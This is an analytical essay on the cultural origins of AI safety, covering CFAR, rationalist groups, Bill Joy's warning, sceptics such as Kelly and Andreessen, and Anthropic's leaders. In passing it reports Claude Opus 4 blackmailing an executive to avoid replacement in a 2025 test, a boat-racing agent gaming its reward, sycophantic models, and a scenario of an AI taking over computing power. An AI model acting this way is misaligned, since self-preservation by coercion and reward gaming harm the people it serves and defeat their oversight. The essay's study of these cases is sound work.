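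Salamon's account six years later supported much of this. She had led many people through 90-minute sessions of internal double crux on whether AI risk was real, and she featured the exercise prominently in the workshops largely because it often persuaded people. She now suspects that it helped them talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. A man she calls Bob had burned out working on AI safety, felt happy to go back after a session with her, and burned out again about a year later.

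She blames the lack of feedback. CFAR could quickly see whether guests liked a class or took up a career in AI safety, but it had no good way to tell whether the class helped anyone understand AI. Techniques that persuaded or impressed people therefore survived, regardless of their other effects. Her comparison with the human potential movement rests on this and on the difficulty of noticing a mistake that has altered one's own thinking. However, some programmes for MIRI's researchers did produce useful feedback, and CFAR kept Focusing partly because it helped with actual research.

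Funding also pushed CFAR toward AI safety. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon writes that most donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or might help in some other way. By June 2022, Open Philanthropy alone had given more than $3.5 million, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Salamon also regrets that the staff tried to do something "to" their guests and valued them too narrowly, mainly for their promise as safety researchers or donors.

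In November 2025 CFAR held its first standard workshop since 2022. It no longer aims to recruit people to AI safety, its staff all work part-time, and it advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away. Sabien, who worked there until 2019, has publicly advised against going. He wrote that some staff had put their own agendas ahead of guests' interests, although he thought this caused no problem for at least 95% of guests. He gave few details, which makes the accusation hard to assess, but Salamon's description of her own past motives makes it more plausible.

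### Leverage Research and the other groups

Some rationalist groups did far more damage than CFAR. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, draws on interviews with ten people who had been in or near such groups. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and friends. These ties made people who often distrust outsiders unusually candid, though a reporter with fewer ties might have drawn harsher conclusions.

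Leverage Research was an independent organisation in the Bay Area that hoped to explain all of human psychology. Its "Connection Theory" described how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Researchers drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with their partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Many came to believe in the occult, and the organisation eventually broke into factions that fought one another with rituals.

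Brennan's interviewees did not blame any one person for what went wrong at Leverage. It had many small research groups, and some stayed fairly normal, including one that developed a cryptocurrency. In the worst groups, a trainer who broke a colleague down in a six-hour "debugging" session might be losing sleep over panic attacks from being debugged herself. Most researchers lived, worked and dated within the organisation, and the groups kept secrets even from each other, so the healthier ones could not check the rest. Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter *The Ruffian*, compares the debugging to Scientology. The comparison fits the sessions better than the organisation, which had no common doctrine by the end.

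Brennan describes two other groups. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. One former member thought this teaching had done more harm than the pressure to take drugs or the violations of sexual boundaries, because it took so long to trust people again. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, have been linked to six violent deaths. Brennan thinks their violence followed from their unusual version of decision theory, in which the right response to a threat is always to escalate, but acknowledges that this is speculative because the group has no former members to interview.

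Academics who study abusive groups often treat the groups' beliefs as an excuse and look for the real cause in isolation or lack of sleep. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their beliefs had come first. Former members may prefer to think that they reasoned their way into trouble instead of being manipulated, so their accounts are not conclusive. But if they are right, rationalist culture bears some responsibility. Rationalists praise people for "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever an argument seems to imply. They also teach people to distrust ordinary experts, and some then defer to a more exotic authority. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky promises in his essays an art of thinking that will solve readers' problems and put them among the few who shape humanity's future, and that this promise especially attracts people in desperate circumstances.

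The same habits have served rationalists well at other times, and Brennan credits rationalists with being right early about COVID-19 and AI. In Brennan's view, the good groups differed from the bad in having something practical to do. Residents of Benton House, an early group house, recalled learning to drive, getting a first programming job and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. People from the bad groups recalled ten-hour arguments about what it meant that someone had eaten the last chip.

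Earlier Californian groups went wrong in similar ways without decision theory. Synanon, a drug rehabilitation programme founded in Santa Monica in 1958, was built around "the Game", in which members attacked each other's faults for hours. It grew into a closed community, and in 1978 two members put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of a lawyer who had won a case against it. This supports Brennan's warning about long, inward-looking conversations, and suggests that such a setting can be dangerous whatever the group believes.

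The word "cult" fits these small groups, whose members depended on them for housing, work and friends, better than it fits the industry's leaders, whom Maréchal uses it to describe. It fits the rationalist community as a whole much less well. Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen strange groups, some of which did no harm. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are just more "interestingly dysfunctional" than everyone else. Nobody has compared the rate of abuse among rationalists with the rate in other subcultures.

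### Effects on AI safety

CFAR affected AI safety mainly by bringing people into the field. About 1,900 guests attended its longer programmes, and Salamon writes that some of them went to work at MIRI or helped found the Future of Life Institute. That institute later organised the March 2023 open letter on pausing AI, one of the clearest calls for the industry to stop, so a training scene with some Californian habits helped produce the letter.

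The workshops may also have narrowed the range of ideas in a field that was then very small. Salamon says she favoured guests who thought in "MIRI-ish ways" and often kept quiet about her own views when they conflicted with MIRI's. At CFAR's AI risk workshops for computer scientists, which ran from 2018 to 2020, she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks because she wanted to impress people. A newcomer could have concluded that the experts agreed more than they did.

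Any such effect on research priorities seems to have faded. MIRI favoured mathematical theory, but the field has since turned to experiments, often inside companies on which CFAR has had little influence. The main arguments that AI is dangerous, such as Good's and Omohundro's, predate the workshops and do not depend on Focusing or frank conversation. The workshops matter more to anyone who treats the number of worried researchers as evidence in itself, because people who became worried through the same exercise with the same instructors did not do so independently.

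Beliefs about AI had a clearer effect on the community's social life. Brennan describes people who were convinced that humanity might soon die out but lacked the skills to do anything about it. Some drifted between small grants and badly run non-profits. Others decided that their depression or poor concentration was helping to doom the world, and would try almost anything to cure it, which made them easy to exploit. Brennan asks rationalists to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to stop treating people's lives as pointless if they do something else.

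## The Wired-era optimists who dismissed superintelligence risk

Several prominent members of the culture that Barbrook and Cameron described have rejected the fear of superintelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, the magazine at the centre of their 1995 essay, called superhuman AI a myth. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who wrote for Wired in the 1990s, thinks both the hype and the fear come from misunderstanding what AI is. Marc Andreessen, an investor who earlier helped write the Mosaic web browser, calls the fear a superstition. If AI safety simply continued the Californian ideology, these men should have been among its first supporters. Wired published a famous warning in April 2000, but its author met resistance from people he knew well.

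### Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a Silicon Valley computer company. In the autumn of 1998, in a hotel bar after a technology conference, the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage arguing that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy saw some merit in the argument and was disturbed to find that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

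In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). All three might produce things that copy themselves, so one robot could become many, he wrote, whereas a bomb blows up only once. Small groups could also cause a disaster with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons had required. Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough to build an intelligent robot, and that a robot species would soon follow.

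Joy said little about machines with badly specified goals, which later became the main worry in AI safety. His pessimism came from spending twenty years trying to make computers reliable, which led him to conclude that engineers overestimate their ability to design things.

He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the international ban that followed in 1972. He admitted that inspectors would have to check private companies on an unprecedented scale. His example is less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its weapons programme.

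### The replies to Joy

The argument began among acquaintances. *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* (Clements, 2000) quotes a March 2000 message in which Max More, the founder of the Extropians, described a private Wired email list where members were already discussing Joy's essay. One member had criticised Wired for publishing the essay, and Stewart Brand and Howard Rheingold had replied.

John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had ignored how society shapes technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that futurists of the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened, because protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours slowed the technology down. Consumer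 boycotts were already slowing genetically modified food in the same way. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of the reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) added that people who look only at technology come to see its path as unavoidable.

This is a good answer to fatalism, but it doesn't justify complacency. Brown and Duguid argued that Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, helped prevent it by raising the alarm. If so, a warning may turn out wrong because people acted on it. Their view of robots has also held up poorly. They wrote that machines could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. Language models have since learned to use language better than five-year-olds.

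In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the danger and wrote that he often ended up defending him against people who thought the technologies Joy feared were impossible. But he considered nanotechnology the inevitable result of making things smaller, and believed a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to terrorists. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up only the most dangerous designs. For example, they could build tiny machines that cannot copy themselves without fetching the instructions from a secure central server.

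Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which he estimated did less than a thousandth as much damage as computers and networks did good. Defenders improved their software after each attack. That method works only if people survive the early attacks, and Joy worried about accidents that they might not survive. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more intensely to a deadly threat, which is plausible once they have recognised it.

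More was angrier in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), where he called relinquishment unworkable, because six billion people would never agree to it, and "ethically appalling", because the same technologies might cure disease and ageing. Joy feared human extinction, but More said he already saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves. Even so, he ranked runaway AI well above genetic engineering as a danger, complained that it had received less attention than nanotechnology, and asked for more thought about how to limit it.

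Yudkowsky, whose institute still aimed to hasten superhuman AI when it opened in July 2000, was then on More's side of this argument.

### Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in April 2017, Kelly objected to graphs like one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which put animals, ordinary people, geniuses and future machines on a single rising line. In his view, nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus this way. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but is worse than a person at most other things. Kelly argued that AI will likewise be better than people in some ways and worse in others, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

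Two replies accept that intelligence has many dimensions but deny that this makes the phrase meaningless. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball. The position requires running, throwing and hitting, but every professional is better than the author at all three, and so is plainly the better player. A reader objected that people know which skills a centre fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence.

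Stuart Russell argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine would not need to surpass people in every dimension of intelligence to pose a risk. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, including for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only where people let them.

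Kelly's description of AI has held up well. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that AI combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. But his conclusion does not follow from his description. Today's models find security holes in important software far faster than people did, and being bad at catching a ball would not make them less dangerous to a hospital's computers.

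### The claim that general minds are impossible

Kelly also denied that human intelligence is general. He sees it as a specialised kind that evolved to help humans survive. He argued that engineers always have to make trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

Trade-offs are strictest when resources are fixed. A human brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, but a company can give an AI system more computers. A large general system may do worse at each of several tasks than a specialised system of the same size and still beat a person at all of them. The danger also does not require a single all-purpose mind. Eric Drexler, whose book on nanotechnology had alarmed Joy, argued at Bostrom's Oxford institute in 2019 that superhuman abilities could come from many specialised AI services working together. Kelly expected something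 similar, which he called a society of minds.

The strongest evidence against Kelly is the language model. Earlier AI systems mostly did one job, such as playing Go or reading handwritten digits, but a single language model can translate a contract, write software and explain a proof. Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who concluded in January that "generality has been achieved" and that people should move on to new questions. Someone with a stricter definition of AGI could disagree, but Kelly expected a general-purpose AI, like a Swiss army knife, to do none of its jobs very well, and language models now do some of theirs very well.

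*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends a stronger claim than Kelly's, that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that would have to be copied. It rejects the common reply that computers must be able to simulate brains because brains are physical. Even if computers cannot simulate brains, a machine might outperform people without copying them, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Kelly uses the same comparison with flight. It also weakens his claim that only something like living tissue could think much as people do at a reasonable cost, at least as a reason to dismiss the risk, because a dangerous machine would not have to think as people do.

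Some safety researchers have answered such proofs with parody. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April Fools' Day, gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has several dimensions, yet some machines, such as lorries, are clearly larger than people.

### The claim that intelligence has limits

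According to Kelly, believers in an intelligence explosion assume that intelligence can grow without limit. He replied that every physical quantity known to science is finite, and asked what evidence there was that humans had not already reached the maximum intelligence.

But a limit could lie far above human ability, and people have no particular reason to think they are near it. Evolution had to work with slow nerve cells and a limited supply of food. In chess, where anyone can measure the difference, programs passed the world champion in 1997 and kept improving for decades. Good's argument about machines that design better machines does not need endless growth, since a few rounds of improvement might be enough.

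Kelly had a stronger argument when he asked for evidence of exponential progress. When he put the question to Kurzweil, Kurzweil replied that each new level of AI takes exponentially more computing power and complexity than the last. Kelly took this to mean that effort was growing exponentially while results improved only gradually. Later experience partly supports him, since developers have often had to multiply their computing power for each steady gain in accuracy.

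Other measures do show exponential growth. In 2025 the testing organisation METR rated software tasks by how long they took skilled people, and found that the length of task a leading model could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This covers only one kind of ability, but Kelly had said he could not find such regular doubling anywhere.

### The claim that thinking is not enough

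Kelly made his best argument earlier, in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He accepted that a machine smarter than people might well appear before 2045, but asked what would happen the next day and answered, "not much." He was responding to a scenario from Yudkowsky's institute, in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how proteins fold, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later, FedEx delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a nanotechnology device.

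Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems like these "thinkism." Nobody can learn how cells age just by reading published research, because the necessary experiments have not been done, and they can go no faster than cells grow. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would discover nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, so someone still has to check them against the real thing.

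Yudkowsky had argued nearly the opposite a few months earlier, in his 2008 essay "That Alien Message". He suggested that scientists extract only a tiny part of the information in their data. He wrote that a perfect reasoner watching webcam footage of a falling apple might consider general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame.

Protein folding has since tested both views. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, which could take years to find a single shape. This was far more than Kelly's post would lead one to expect from computation. But the program had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over five decades, which is far more data than three frames.

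Mathematics and programming require no colliders or cell cultures, and AI has advanced especially fast in both. An AI that wanted influence could also do a great deal with software and persuasion before it needed a laboratory. Kelly's argument therefore counts heavily against a takeover within two days and against quick cures for ageing, but much less against a loss of control that takes ten years, which many safety researchers consider more likely.

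### What Kelly says now

In 2017 Kelly conceded that the chance of a superhuman AI was above zero and agreed that engineers should try to give AI values like our own. He compared the risk to that of an asteroid strike, which deserves some research but should not determine how people plan cities.

In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, published in The Technium, Kelly compares today's theories of intelligence with early theories of electricity, and expects them all, including his own, to prove profoundly wrong. In *Three Modes of Cognition*, Kelly (2026) concedes that language models already greatly exceed people in intelligence that comes from books. He thinks they still lack a reliable sense of the physical world and the ability to keep learning. A model repeats the same mistake until its developer trains a new version, whereas a new employee improves every day.

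He somewhat exaggerates the second problem when he says that ChatGPT forgets every correction by the next conversation. It has been able to store notes about its users since 2024. But storing notes is not the same as learning a skill, and he is right that researchers are still looking for a good way to make models learn continuously. Engineers might eventually overcome this objection, unlike his 2017 objection that the idea of superintelligence was meaningless.

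Kelly still finds talk of the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, close to religion. He told Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, that people expect AI either to bring heaven or to kill everyone, which he considers silly. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects slow, uneven improvement that keeps creating new problems. He also thinks people can recognise a singularity only afterwards, as with the invention of language. Many in the industry disagree. Two months later, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley's leaders believed AI was already driving change faster than people could keep up.

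His complaint about heaven and hell fits some enthusiasts better than the researchers Gilman mentions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction this decade above ten per cent. That estimate is terrifying, but it allows for many outcomes other than extinction or paradise.

### Jaron Lanier

Lanier's objection is that AI is a misleading name for work that people have done, whereas Kelly thinks it consists of many new kinds of mind. In 2014 the website Edge published Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* and invited other scientists to respond. His main example was automatic translation. The programs rely on enormous numbers of sentences that human translators have translated, and constantly need new ones as language changes. The translators receive nothing and lose work, while the public admires the machine.

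He thought the fear of superintelligence made this worse, because it encourages people to treat programs as beings. He compared it to religions in which people meant to serve a god but in practice served the priests. He also argued that the danger lies in what a program can do in the physical world. If someone designs a cheap drone that kills people, he said, it hardly matters whether a terrorist, a teenager or an AI is directing it. He proposed controlling such devices and paying the people whose data the programs use.

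Russell answered him on Edge with a point about optimisation. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values when this improves the objective even slightly. For example, a program that runs a building's heating and is judged only on cost will let the rooms freeze in winter. This happens whether or not anyone regards the program as a being, and regardless of whose data it learned from.

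This reply does not refute Lanier's point about translators, because that point is about who gets paid. He also warned in the Guardian in 2023 that people might use the technology to make themselves so unintelligible to one another, or so insane, that they no longer acted sensibly enough to survive.

### Marc Andreessen

Andreessen is openly hostile to AI safety in a way that Kelly and Lanier are not. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023, he argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He called it a category error to think AI could want to kill anyone, because it is not alive and evolution has not made it fight for survival as living things do. He also described the people who warn about AI as "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the two groups that supported the American ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely believed that drink was harmful, and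 the bootleggers hoped to profit from selling it illegally.

Russell's heating program is a counterexample to the first argument, since it has no desires and freezes the tenants anyway. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email and let them discover that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace them. In one version its own model, Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The experiment shows that a system can act to preserve itself without being alive, though not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

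Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, went further and said that slowing AI down would cause deaths, which it called a form of murder. In 2000, More had made a similar argument against Joy, while also wanting protection against runaway AI. The manifesto also calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) quotes this line as an example of writing that expects AI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Andreessen meant the comparison to alchemy as praise, whereas Farrell had used it to criticize Yudkowsky's hopes.

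Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes Kelly, Brand, Kurzweil and Wired's co-founder Louis Rossetto, so he claims the same intellectual ancestors that critics assign to AI safety.

### One culture, opposite conclusions

Joy, Kurzweil and More all believed that machines could surpass people and that this would be dangerous. Joy wanted to stop developing them, while Kurzweil and More wanted to continue. Kelly, who belonged to much the same circle, accepted in 2008 that such machines might come but saw little to fear, and he later denied that the idea made sense. He is a firm technological determinist, which shows that someone can believe technology's advance is unstoppable without fearing where it leads.

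Their disagreements depend more on specific questions, such as whether one system can be good at nearly everything and how much it could achieve without experiments. Money may also matter, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also have money in AI, and they signed the statement about extinction.

A critic can fairly answer that a cause need not affect everyone the same way. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. The culture around Wired may have made people more likely to fear superintelligence, if only because its members were discussing the subject when hardly anyone else was. To show this, someone would have to compare the rate of such fear among them with the rate among engineers in, say, Boston or Tokyo who knew as much about computers. A handful of famous writers cannot settle the question, but they show that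 belonging to the culture was not enough to make someone fear AI.

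## Belief in technological progress

A person who believes in technological progress may think that technology has made life better so far, that more of it is good by default, or that advanced AI could bring a vastly better world. Someone can hold any one of these beliefs and reject the others.

There is good evidence that technology has improved people's lives. In 1800 roughly four in ten children died before age five, and now about one in twenty-five does, largely because of cleaner water, vaccines and better food. Nearly everyone in AI safety accepts this, but so do most of the field's critics, including Barbrook and Cameron, so the belief does not tie the field to Silicon Valley.

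People who think technology is good by default put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop it. A safety researcher took this position in a forum comment on a 2022 essay that had urged the field to consider slowing AI down. The researcher thought most of the essay's arguments were good, but wrote that technological progress had driven humanity's success and so set a "huge prior" against stopping almost any technology. This means the researcher is nearly sure, before looking at the evidence in a particular case, that stopping a technology would be a mistake. The researcher makes an exception for AI because it might cause extinction, but thinks complaints about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation do not justify one, because similar complaints would have blocked much past progress. Andreessen starts from the same presumption in his manifesto but makes no exception for AI.

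The historical record supports this presumption less than it seems to. Past technologies did damage that people survived and then corrected, but nobody could have recorded a technology that killed everyone. A long run of good results is therefore weak evidence that a fatal one is unlikely.

Hope for a vastly better world is common even among AI's fiercest opponents. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, but Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

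### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument about how much a vastly better future is worth begins as an argument for haste. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, observed that the stars are burning energy which an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. Every delay in settling space therefore costs lives that people could have lived. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

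1. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars.
2. A civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could use each star to power about 10^42 computer operations per second.
3. Simulating one human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once.
4. If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 lives a second.

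Because some people doubt that a computer could have experiences, Bostrom also gave a figure for biological people. If ten billion of them could live around each star, every second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom then argued that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could delay technology by decades at most. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, and an extra 1% chance of extinction would lose the same amount on average. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In his view, utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should therefore make reducing this risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

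This reasoning removes the case for rushing but still assumes that settling the galaxies would be good. Bostrom assumed that the future lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, since people usually think present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the galaxies could surely provide decent conditions. But a capable civilisation could also be cruel, and if it filled the galaxies with miserable people, it would be better never to settle them. Bostrom could count such an outcome as an existential catastrophe, but he still assumes that a good outcome is possible and worth almost any wait.

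He also counts it as a loss when people who might have lived are never born, which many philosophers deny. Effective altruists have mostly kept the part of his argument about safety. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, the phrase now usually refers to the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly, rather than from settling it late.

### Optimism and fear at Anthropic

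Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written at length about both the good and the harm that AI could do. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he focuses on risks because they are the only thing standing between humanity and "a fundamentally positive future".

He took the title from "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", a poem that Richard Brautigan wrote in January 1967 as poet-in-residence at the California Institute of Technology. The Diggers, a street theatre and activist group in San Francisco, first published it through their own small press, which then gave away 1,500 copies of a collection named after it. Brautigan imagines a world where animals and computers live in harmony and machines look after people, who no longer have to work and can return to nature. Critics still disagree about whether he meant it. Some find the idea of machines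 watching over everyone sinister and read the poem as a joke mocking such hopes. In the 1970s, a group of Berkeley hackers took the name Loving Grace Cybernetics and ran a public computer bulletin board in a record shop.

Amodei's title therefore comes from the mixture of hippie ideals and computing that Barbrook and Cameron described, but his argument owes much less to it. He estimates that major discoveries, such as new ways to measure or edit cells, come about once a year and together drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, because a few gifted people have made many of them and some could have come decades earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to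 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Like Kelly in his attack on "thinkism", he expects experiments to limit the pace, and he doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year.

Amodei expects AI to improve health and relieve poverty almost by its nature. He sees no strong reason to think it will advance democracy or peace in the same way, because it will also improve propaganda and surveillance. He writes that people will have to fight for a good political outcome.

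Amodei's second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared on 26 January 2026. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear in one country around 2027, and then asks what a national security adviser should fear. His answers include the new country's own intentions, terrorists who might use its help, a dictator who might control it, mass unemployment, and the shock of so much change at once. The last of these makes progress itself a danger, since faster progress in biology, for example, might let people raise their own intelligence and make them less stable or hungrier for power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

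Amodei still thinks the odds are good and expects "a hugely better world" beyond the dangers. The comparison with adolescence makes his optimism easier to believe than it should be. Most teenagers grow up, and none can choose to remain a child, but nobody has seen another civilisation go through this stage. Amodei wishes he could ask aliens how they survived it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a former technology journalist, uses the word "optimist" differently. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech given in Berkeley in October 2025, Clark (2025) defined technology optimists as people who think AGI is possible, will be powerful and may be close, and pessimists as people who think it is impossible. An optimist in this sense expects the technology to go far but may or may not expect the result to be good. By this definition Yudkowsky is an optimist, and Kelly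 was a pessimist in 2017.

Clark is also hopeful that people can align AI, though he told the audience he was "deeply afraid". He described a boat-racing game that he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. The program controlling the boat earned points for hitting certain targets, so instead of finishing the race it kept circling back to the same ones, crashing and catching fire along the way. Clark sees no real difference between that boat and a language model that has learned to please its users. He wants companies to listen more to the public, and said the rest of the world deserves a vote on what happens.

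### Presenting AGI as history's next step

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, February 2026) compares *Machines of Loving Grace* with "The Intelligence Age", a much shorter essay that Sam Altman published a few weeks before it. Barkett, of Columbia University, was looking for a "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from the study of science and society for a shared picture of the good future that technology will bring. He found the same four moves in both essays.

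Altman and Amodei each distance themselves from hype and then make enormous promises. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Both present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman describes an Intelligence Age that follows the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. He summarizes years of research, investment and rivalry as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the decisions people made. Both mention risks but don't adjust their forecasts to account for them. The futures they describe would be hard to reach without companies like theirs, yet they say almost nothing about profits or competitors.

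Barkett argues that two rivals with such different styles would not have written such similar essays unless something in their position pushed them to. If AGI is simply the next step, people who want a different future seem behind the times, and the companies never have to answer them.

Two essays are thin evidence that a company's position shapes what its leader writes. Barkett studied no essays about AI's benefits by academics or officials, which might contain the same rhetorical moves, and he acknowledges that his method cannot show whether readers believed any of it. He is also a little hard on Amodei, who wrote that the triumph of liberal democracy was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". The accusation fits Amodei's later essay better, where he calls humanity's test "inevitable" and suggests that AI may have been bound to come ever since people learned to control fire.

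### Choosing which technologies come first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development as a middle way between racing ahead and stopping. He argued that people should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, a government might fund faster vaccine production before funding research that makes viruses easier to build. In AI, this would mean learning how to control powerful systems before building them.

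Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea called "d/acc" in a November 2023 essay that partly responded to Andreessen's manifesto. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as indoor air filters, which protect against both natural and engineered diseases and are almost useless as weapons. He prefers such tools partly because they don't need a central authority to control them.

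Differential development and d/acc both go further than the forum researcher's single exception for AI. People who follow either idea don't presume that a technology is beneficial just because it is new, and this applies to biology, surveillance and weapons as well as AI. But Bostrom and Buterin still expect the right inventions to deal with most of the dangers that other inventions create. Buterin keeps much of the Valley's enthusiasm and thinks delay usually does serious harm.

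But he treats AI as a special case. In January 2025 he discussed two measures that Andreessen would reject. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, in case liability was not enough, described how governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

However, it is hard to know in advance which technologies to speed up. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as a step towards alignment. A committee following Bostrom's principle at the time would probably have chosen to speed this work up. But the method later helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use, which brought a lot of money into the race to build more powerful models.

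### Hans Jonas and precaution

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave survival the same priority without hoping for a technological paradise. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people's power to change the world had outgrown their ability to foresee the results. He concluded that when forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the bad ones, because they may get another chance at an improvement they turn down but cannot reverse human extinction.

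Jonas also thought that nobody may gamble humanity's existence to make life better. Suppose a machine had a 90% chance of bringing paradise and a 10% chance of causing extinction. Someone who reasons like Bostrom would ask how good the paradise was and whether waiting would lower the risk. Jonas would refuse, however good the paradise. He would allow so large a gamble only to escape a disaster of the same size. He was suspicious of utopias in general and thought people were already worth preserving as they are. He wrote much of the book against the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whose thinking centred on hope for a transformed world.

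Jonas's rule is less helpful when refusing a technology is also dangerous. If advanced AI might prevent an engineered plague, there are frightening forecasts both for building it and for refusing it, and people still have to estimate how likely each one is.

### Whether the case for AI risk needs a utopia

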